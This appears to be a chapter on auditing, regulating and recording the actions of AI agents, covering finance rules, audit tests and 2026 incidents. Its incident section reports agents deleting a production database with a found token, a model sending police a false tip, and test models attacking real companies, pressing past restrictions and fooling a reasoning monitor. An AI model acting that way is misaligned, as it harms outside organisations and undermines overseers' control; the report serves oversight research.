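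If the distributor buys a second agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs and recommend which to reject, this will be a high-risk use from December 2027. The exception in Article 6(3) of the AI Act will not apply because the agent profiles people. The distributor will have to tell applicants about the system, appoint an overseer who can reverse its recommendations, and keep its logs. If existing employees can apply, the distributor must also inform them and their representatives before it starts using the agent.

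Article 22 already applies. If a recruiter approves all 340 rejections in an hour, she spends less than 11 seconds on each, and a court could easily conclude that the agent made the decisions. The exceptions are unlikely to help. Applicants who need a job may not be free to refuse consent, and the distributor would have trouble proving that automated rejection was necessary when it could read 400 applications by hand. A proper review of the 340, at three minutes each, would take 17 hours. For a company of this size, that would probably cost less than defending the rushed approvals.

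## What financial supervisors and auditors ask to see

Financial supervisors examine banks regularly and can demand their internal records, whereas an authority might never ask how the distributor's hiring agent works unless an applicant complains. Supervisors were asking banks how they control their models long before AI agents existed, so expectations about evidence are more developed in finance than elsewhere, but those expectations still have large gaps for agents.

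### Model risk at American banks

From April 2011, the main guidance on model risk for American banks was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused.

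Supervisors expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models and to document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it was weak. People independent of the model's development had to validate it by examining its logic, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with what later happened. Internal auditors checked that the bank followed its own procedures. The bank also had to validate models it bought, even if the vendor kept the code secret.

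All of this served what the guidance called "effective challenge", which meant criticism from people who understand the model, are objective about it and have enough influence to get it changed. A validator whose bonus depended on the launch date, for example, would not meet the objectivity condition. The three conditions resemble those Sterz and colleagues set for human oversight.

The method works less well for agents. A bank can compare a thousand predicted defaults with a thousand outcomes, but an agent chooses its own series of tool calls, and its vendor may replace the underlying model before the next annual review.

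The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued jointly, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and want each bank to tailor its controls to its own risks. Like other US supervisory guidance, it does not have the force of law. Examiners can't penalise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of binding rules.

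SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase quoted in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The guidance therefore still covers a bank's credit-scoring formula, but not an agent that decides when to use the formula and what to do with the score.

Banks are still responsible for controlling their agents despite the exclusion. According to Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, the same footnote states that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on any system the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, makes the same argument. A bank could reasonably keep applying the old practices of inventory, independent validation and monitoring to its agents, although no current text explains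 how.

The agencies promised to follow up with a formal request for information on how banks manage these risks. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the request was still only planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. Meanwhile, examiners were questioning banks in writing and in conversation but not yet prescribing anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. A request for information would create no duties. Five agencies had already asked for views on AI in March 2021, including whether any clarification would help (CFPB, *Agencies seek wide range of views*).

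### What FINRA suggests to brokers

Brokers get more specific advice from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision. FINRA publishes an annual report on what its examiners see. The 2026 edition, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of agents, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Three of the concerns FINRA (2025) lists there bear directly on oversight and records. The examples and evidence in this table are illustrative.

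| FINRA's concern | Example at a broker | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: the agent acts without a person's approval | It closes a fraud alert that no employee has read | A list of actions that need approval, and proof that the software enforces it |
| Authority: the agent goes beyond what the user intended | Asked to summarise an account, it changes the customer's address | The agent's permissions, and a log of the tool calls the software refused |
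| Auditability: many steps make an outcome hard to trace | It dismisses a suspicious trade after 30 tool calls | A linked record of every step, with the data it read |

FINRA invites firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve people, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent does. For generative AI in general, it suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and check regularly for errors and bias. It also recommends that firms review the default settings of vendors' tools, which would help them notice if an update replaced manual approval with an automated reviewer.

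The report makes clear that none of this creates a legal requirement. FINRA also does not specify how often a firm should check outputs or what check would be sufficient.

FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more concrete than the earlier edition. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests practices that include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether.

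By that standard, the distributor should not use its invoice agent in its present form. The suggestion also fits poorly with what brokers are planning. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, included agents that execute trades among the kinds that member firms were beginning to explore. A firm could reconcile the two by letting an agent prepare a trade or payment for an employee to release, but it would then depend on how carefully the employee reads.

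### Older duties that agents do not escape

Ruppert stresses that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral, so a broker's existing duties continue when an agent does the work. Record-keeping is the clearest example. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 specify which records a broker must make and how long it must keep them, generally three or six years. The SEC enforces these rules even when nobody has lost money. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties, largely because employees had discussed business in private messages that the firms did not preserve.

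These records clearly include any email an agent sends to a customer about an investment. It is less clear whether they include the text that passes between the model and its tools. Keeping that text is safer, because a broker can't recreate it later.

A broker can keep electronic records in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system with an audit trail that lets it recreate the original after any change or deletion. The hash chain described earlier would not be enough on its own, because it can show that someone altered a record but not what the original contained.

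Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must describe the factors that actually counted in the decision. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues suggests that an agent can easily give a specific but false reason for a decision. A lender that copied such a reason into its refusal letter would misinform the applicant. To support the letter, the lender would need the applicant's data as the agent received it and a test of which changes to that data reverse the decision. If the lender cannot identify the real reasons, it should not let the agent refuse credit.

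Singapore has taken a more direct approach to AI in finance than the American bank agencies. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls in areas such as testing, human oversight and changes. An agent that freezes customers' accounts would therefore need stricter controls than one that drafts meeting notes. MAS leaves institutions to work out most of the details, but it expects them to include agents in the inventory.

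### How an auditor tests an approval

Supervisors' expectations become more definite when someone has to test them. Auditors have an established method for this, which works as well for a distributor as for a bank. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether clerks approved every November payment that fell outside the agent's boundary.

The auditor begins with a walkthrough, following one invoice from the email inbox to the bank statement and asking at each step what could go wrong and what would stop it. She does this to find out whether the control could work as designed. If the agent could send a payment without going through the clerk's screen, for example, there would be little point in examining the clerk's approvals.

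Next, the auditor needs a list of every payment that should have been approved. She builds it from the bank statement and the supplier file, because the approval log contains only payments that somebody approved. She finds 960 payments that were to new suppliers or for 5,000 euros or more, but the log lists only 948. The other twelve went out without approval because the approval service was offline for 20 minutes on 18 November and the payment system let everything through.

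She investigates all 12 and draws 60 of the other 948 at random, enough to put the failure rate below 5% if she finds no failures. She inspects the records for each payment, then matches the invoice, order and delivery note herself.

| What she checks | Payments that pass, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The log has an entry reading "approved" | 60 |
| The approver had authority for that amount | 60 |
| The approval came before the payment | 58 |
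| The clerk opened the order and the delivery note | 47 |
| The auditor would also have approved the payment | 59 |

The fourth row shows that in 13 cases, or 22%, the clerk approved the payment without opening the documents she was supposed to compare. An auditor who read only the first row would miss this and report a perfect result. Only one of the 60 payments was wrong, but this is weak evidence that the reviews work. Nearly all the invoices were honest, so a clerk who approved everything without checking would have done almost as well.

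Finally, the auditor evaluates the failures. She asks whether the 13 unread cases came from one clerk, from late afternoons or from everybody, because each would need a different remedy. The two late approvals suggest that someone can pay first and get approval afterwards. She also asks how large a loss the weakness could have allowed, because a failure that did no harm in November may be expensive if it happens again. The outage is probably the most serious finding, because payments had no size limit for 20 minutes.

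The 5,000-euro limit takes less work to audit. If ordinary software enforces it, the same input always gives the same result, so the auditor can try one payment just below the limit and one just above it, then check that nobody changed the software during the year. She can't test the agent's judgement this way, because it can vary from one run to the next.

### Why "approved" is not evidence of review

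An "approved" entry shows that someone, or some software, used the clerk's account to send an approval at a certain time. It does not show that she saw the right documents, compared them or would have refused a bad payment. She might have clicked without reading, or a colleague might have used her login.

Auditors had to judge whether a signature on paper reflected an effective review long before organisations used AI agents. In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, warned that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The board expected auditors to find out what the reviewer looked at, what would have made her ask questions, and what happened when she did.

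For the distributor, better evidence would include what the clerk's screen showed, which documents she opened and what she asked the warehouse. Each of these can mislead. For example, a document may stay open for six minutes because the clerk left her desk, and if she knows the auditor counts opened files, she can open them all without reading them. A record of refusals is harder to fake, though a month without any may mean that nothing needed to be refused.

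The planted invoices suggested earlier are more persuasive because they test the result, but the auditor would still want to know who chose them and whether the clerks were warned.

The distributor's outside auditors may never do any of this. Their job is to find errors large enough to mislead readers of the annual accounts, and sometimes they can do this by testing payments directly instead of relying on the approvals. If they set that threshold at a million euros, a forged invoice for 4,200 would not concern them much. A clean audit opinion on the accounts is therefore not an assessment of the agent. If the finance director wants one, she has to ask internal auditors or hire someone to do it.

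### Frameworks and certificates

An auditor also needs criteria for what good control looks like. Many companies take theirs from COSO, a committee of five American accounting and finance associations whose framework most US-listed companies use to assess their financial controls. In 2026 COSO published guidance on applying that framework to generative AI. The framework has five components, and they translate fairly easily to the invoice agent:

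- The control environment covers who owns the agent and whether the head of accounts can refuse a request to raise its limits.
- Risk assessment covers what could go wrong, including fraud by someone who knows the limits.
- Control activities are the limits and approvals themselves.
- Information and communication covers the decision records, and whether a clerk's doubts reach someone who can act on them.
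- Monitoring covers sample checks, and what the company does about the errors it finds.

COSO's approach is useful mainly because it puts the agent into a system that finance staff and auditors already know. It also discourages a company from treating the approval button as its only control. But applying the framework takes judgement, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether 13 unread cases in 60 amount to a serious weakness.

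Some vendors offer a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body examines the documents, then checks whether the organisation follows them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

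A certificate is decent evidence that a vendor has a process and that someone independent has looked at it. It does not prove that any particular agent is accurate, that its logs are complete or that its reviewers catch mistakes. The vendor also chooses the scope, so it might certify the department that develops its chatbot and print the certification logo on a brochure for its payment agent. Before relying on a certificate, the distributor should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor uses and explains why it leaves others out.

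The certificate also does not cover the distributor's own arrangements. The distributor's clerks may approve payments without reading them even if the vendor logs every tool call.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Later reviews of the company were more searching and relied on material the public could not read. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued, among other things, that misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR reviewed that argument in October using the internal version.

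In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report has a detailed appendix on monitoring, but someone who had read only that report would have had too favourable a view of one of the main safeguards.

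Even so, the reviewers relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote. In an auditor's terms, they read the company's description of its controls and some of its own test results, but did not draw a sample themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It also accepted that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

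The next reviews showed both the value and the drawbacks of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it meant.

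Outside review can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that "audit" is the right word for such work yet. AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She worries that safety standards cannot develop if they must rest on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can keep most of a client's papers confidential partly because everyone knows the accounting rules they apply.

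The distributor is in an easier position than Anthropic because an auditor can test its claim that a clerk approved every payment of 5,000 euros or more before it was made against a bank statement. To do this, she needs confidential material, including suppliers' prices, refused payments and the list of outages. If the distributor had given her only a policy and a selection of good examples, she would never have learned what happened on 18 November.

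### Are the expectations too vague?

Bankers complain that they have to guess what supervisors want. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked federal regulators to clarify how their guidance on models and vendors applies to AI. CBA (2025) wanted practical improvements to the existing guidance and opposed a comprehensive overhaul. Six months later SR 26-2 excluded the newest systems, which was little help to bankers. American Banker objects that they must now work out many of the problems with agents themselves.

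When expectations are vague, a large bank can employ a team to interpret them, but a small one may avoid useful agents altogether or buy whatever its vendor describes as compliant. Two examiners can also interpret the same log differently. Vendors have little reason to record who approved a limit if no customer can point to a rule that requires it.

Organisations could easily satisfy a fixed list of fields without any real oversight. If a regulator required a "human approval" field, vendors would supply one marked "approved", whether or not anyone had reviewed the decision. The right contents also depend on the work. An invoice agent's record needs the supplier's bank account, while a lender's needs the factors behind a refusal. A list written for chatbots in 2024 might have left out tool calls, the most important part of an agent's record. The EU AI Act largely avoids such a list, setting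 minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification.

The rules for brokers combine fixed record-keeping requirements with a general duty of supervision, which may be a workable compromise. Rule 17a-3 has long required brokers to record specific details of each customer order, including the terms, the account, the time and who entered or accepted the order. Fixed fields work there because orders are much alike. FINRA's separate supervision rule sets a general principle that each firm must have a system reasonably designed for its own business.

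Regulators could divide the requirements for agents in the same way. They could require a short core record for every consequential action, like the one suggested earlier for the distributor's payments, and set only general principles for the rest, including how many cases people review and how the company knows that the reviews work. The core record would let an auditor assemble the full population of actions without first negotiating with four vendors. It would not show whether a clerk had read the invoice, so she would still have to test that.

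## What recent incidents show about failed oversight and missing records

The 20-minute outage in November that let the distributor's agent pay without approval did no harm. Four real organisations had harmful incidents in 2026. A programming agent deleted a company's data, a model sent the police a false tip, several models broke into outside systems during tests, and thieves used a company's own AI tool in a $6.3 billion theft.

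The incidents involved different kinds of failure. Access control fails when a system can do more than its task requires. Judgement fails when an agent takes a harmful action despite having information that gave it reason not to. Detection fails when nobody notices the problem in time to limit the harm, and disclosure fails when the people affected are told late or given a misleading account. Much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in who gets blamed.

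### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers relied on, along with the backups. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the post, a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, deleted everything in nine seconds.

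The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A press article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) adds that the agent found a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, without asking anyone. It used a token (a kind of password for software) that it had found. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

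Access control failed first, because an agent with a test task could reach live data and its backups. The agent also showed poor judgement by guessing at a repair it could not undo. Crane blames failures at both Cursor and Railway, but he has an interest in doing so because his own company kept a powerful token where the agent could find it.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. This account is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The Verge advises readers to be wary of details supplied by the chatbot, and the research on stated reasons described earlier supports that advice. If the list is accurate, it mainly shows that the rules existed only as text for the model to read and that no software enforced them. Railway's record of the request and a log of the agent's earlier tool calls would be better evidence,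 because they could show where the agent found the token and what it had read about the volume.

The loss was noticeable without a log because some of PocketOS's customers cannot operate without its software. Accounts of the recovery differ. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the business took 30 hours to restore and that PocketOS expected to spend weeks reconstructing its data. It also reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. The Verge reports only that PocketOS eventually got the data back. Accounts also differ on the date. Two give Friday 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th, the date in Hackread's report.

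### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

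The model's judgement was poor, since a person with that assignment would probably have known to leave a murder inquiry alone. But the people who designed the exercise let it act on live websites chosen at random, and some were bound to belong to police forces, hospitals or courts. Nothing in the published account suggests that a person or a program checked forms before the model submitted them.

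Anthropic described most of the incidents in its October report as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop. That description fits another case in the report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. It fits the police tip less well, because Fortune mentions no restriction that the model had to work around.

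Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police searched their records only after that, and found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, at most 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notification, and the delay was mainly due to slow detection. A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference, since such deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

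Anthropic and the police both had a record of the tip, but the police had no reason to look for theirs until Anthropic contacted them. The police have confirmed the submission and the spam label, but the explanation of what the model was doing comes only from Anthropic. The company has since notified the other agencies involved in similar cases and is changing how it trains its models.

### Break-ins during security tests

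Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems to decide which safeguards they need. In a typical test, the model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network. In four cases, models attacked real organisations. The table combines Anthropic's two accounts with SecurityWeek's report on the fourth case.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
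| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software in a public repository; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used one company's passwords to get further into its systems | The repository's own security system removed the software after about an hour |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The model used up its computing budget |

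The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Neither company had checked. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the models could attack, and Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

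Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to intervene. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. It began a full search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. It found the first three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Of the three victims, the two that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic also overlooked some transcripts in its search, and it did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August.

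The logs needed to detect the incidents therefore existed all along, but there were too many for people to read. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, and automated filters selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. At two minutes each, a person would need about 160 years of full-time work to read that selection. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity, although a search that depends on a model can miss things, as the first search did.

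Within three days of finding the incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, but its first public explanation was partly wrong. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it accepted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. By then, its researchers had restarted the models at various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw, a method the distributor could use to test a forged invoice.

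Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, whose decision to stop had made Anthropic somewhat optimistic in July, kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

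Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its current safeguards on the first three incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the automated reviewer from Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that treated the targets as simulated. An automated reviewer of the distributor's payments should therefore assess the invoice and the supplier file without seeing the agent's argument for paying. Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the monitors work.

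Oversight can also fail when a monitor is right but human reviewers overrule it. In a separate check of the tasks it uses to train models, Anthropic found that people had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. There were more new tasks than the company could review, as with the distributor's queue when its exception rate triples.

Anthropic has since added software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Its outside testers must now confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Until METR reports, nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic.

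### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance published an incident report five days after the theft. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters article whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, summarises that report.

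In June, the attackers compromised the computer of an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September, they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start the transfers.

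Constantin (2026) writes at one point in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but the sequence of events in the article has them using it to reach the people who worked on the wallets. Neither Constantin nor AsiaOne describes what the tool was for, what permissions it had or whether it should have recognised that something was wrong, so it is impossible to assess the tool's judgement. Access control seems to have failed, because someone with one engineer's computer could use the tool to reach colleagues with more sensitive access. IMDA addresses this risk with the principle that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person who authorises it.

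Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the tool was the only new element. He lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and concludes that "None of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on AI, saying that it is making hacking much easier (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

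The published sequence of events supports Segal. The attackers had already compromised one member of the wallet team in June without any reported help from AI, so they might eventually have reached the others without the tool. Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but he offers no evidence about this theft, and blaming a general trend is more comfortable for Binance than blaming its own permissions. Segal has a commercial interest too, since his company sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls.

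Binance detected part of the attack. It noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who did what on the wallet team. Segal points out that relying on staff to report the next step has a weakness, because an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake must admit to having looked for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but he suggests a simple remedy: a company can promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

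On the day of the theft, an internal alert about large transfers prompted an investigation. The attackers had moved 233 million units of one cryptocurrency in the first four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, so staff also had to cancel permissions the attackers had obtained. They had to work out how to do this during the theft, and rehearsing it beforehand might have saved hours.

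Binance disclosed the incident quickly, but its first account was incomplete. Its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, mentioned one engineer's laptop and about $3 billion in frozen assets. The later report described several compromised computers and $2.85 billion. Binance had labelled the first account as provisional, so the change does not suggest concealment. The company promised to cover customers' losses. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that it has rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. AsiaOne reports that it will also spend more on AI-based detection, but none of these reported measures limits what the internal tool can do.

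### Would approval, narrower access or better logs have helped?

The table's judgement on each case benefits from hindsight, and the judgement on Binance is based on an incomplete description of the systems.

| Case | Prior approval | Narrower access | Better logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Possibly, if the request made clear that live data would be lost | Would have prevented it | Too late to help |
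| Philadelphia tip | Probably, if submitting any form required it | Would have prevented it | Earlier discovery only |
| Anthropic's tests | Possibly, for the first contact with an outside system | Would have prevented it | Little, unless somebody read them during the test |
| Binance | Possibly, if the approver used a separate system | Would probably have slowed the attackers | Possibly an earlier warning after 20 October |

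Narrower access is the most effective safeguard, mainly because it does not depend on the agent's judgement or its supervisor's alertness. If PocketOS's token had worked only in the staging environment, Railway would have rejected the deletion request. Even if the deletion had gone through, a copy of the backups beyond the token's reach would have limited the damage. Haiku 4.5 could have practised on copies of web pages. Anthropic believes that its test incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

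Some work needs internet access, though. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet for a test, and that the model had taken unauthorised actions there. The test could not have run without the connection, so safety depended on live monitoring and on the model's judgement. A company whose agent has to email customers or pay suppliers is in the same position.

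Prior approval is harder to assess because it depends on what the approver would have seen. A developer who has approved dozens of routine commands may well approve another that deletes a volume identified only by a code, just as most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A warning that the volume held live customer data and all its backups would have given the developer a much better chance of catching the mistake. Even a hurried reviewer of the police tip would probably have stopped at the words "unsolved murder". A person cannot realistically approve every action in a 34-hour security test, but the first connection to any address outside the test could have required approval, since no such connection should occur in a sealed environment.

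At Binance, an approver would have helped only if the attackers could not also control the approver's account. A cumulative limit on transfers, like the one suggested for the distributor's suppliers, might have helped more if nobody could change it with an engineer's credentials. The limit would need to be high enough to allow ordinary customer withdrawals, so it would have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

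Better logs would not have prevented any of these incidents, and in at least two of them the relevant records existed but nobody was reading them. Anthropic had transcripts of all the attacks, but it did not search the transcripts from April onward until July, or the one from January until August. The police had the tip in their own files. A company in that position would gain more from an automatic alert on a few events that should never happen, such as a test system contacting the internet, than from a more detailed log. In the PocketOS case, however, a fuller log could at least show how the agent got the token.

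### Why incident counts are not a failure rate

Four cases cannot show how often oversight fails, and neither can the available totals. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. But nobody knows how much AI was used in either year. If organisations used three times as much in 2025, the number of incidents per use fell by almost half. The database also covers AI of every kind, so most of its entries may not involve agents.

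The totals depend on what becomes public. A deletion that shuts down car rental companies attracts reporters, but the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not know they had been breached. More reporting or more disclosure by companies would raise the count even if agents behaved no worse. Anthropic's January incident became public only in September, so a count for 2025 could still grow.

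Incidents have no natural unit to count, either. Anthropic's test failures could count as one incident with a common cause, four incidents, or seven separate runs. In a simple total, a tip that went into a spam folder has the same weight as a $6.3 billion theft. Collections built from news stories can also include successes. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has a page, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), on AI systems that blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds.

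Calculating a failure rate requires knowing the number of attempts. Anthropic's July search comes closer to providing a rate than the database does, with six runs that broke into real systems among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate must be higher among runs that had internet access, because the total includes runs in which the model only could have had it. The figure also leaves out any break-ins the search missed, including the one from January.

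## How serious incidents change the adoption of AI

Suppose the distributor's finance director reads that an agent deleted PocketOS's live data in nine seconds. Her own agent has done nothing similar, but it also holds credentials that nobody has checked recently. She has about five choices.

| Response | What the distributor would do | Does it still use an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Remove the agent and have clerks match every invoice | No |
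| Pause | Disconnect the agent for two weeks while the IT department checks its credentials | Depends on the week |
| Restrict | Let the agent compare documents but not pay | Yes |
| Add controls | Keep the payments, with narrower credentials and lower limits | Yes |
| Continue unchanged | Nothing | Yes |

The last column matters because many surveys count only how many companies use agents, so a company that removes its agent's power to make payments is counted the same as one that changes nothing after an incident. Stopping use of the agent would also be expensive, because the clerks would have to work another 300 hours a month. If incidents affect adoption, they are therefore likely to lead mostly to restrictions and added controls, which are harder to count.

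### How one company's incident reaches another

Serious incidents affect AI adoption most directly by changing how managers see risk, but managers have to recognise that their own arrangements are similar. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a software-building service, deleted the live database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating its users' test databases from their live ones. The case received wide coverage, yet nine months later an agent working on a test task at PocketOS could still reach a powerful access token.

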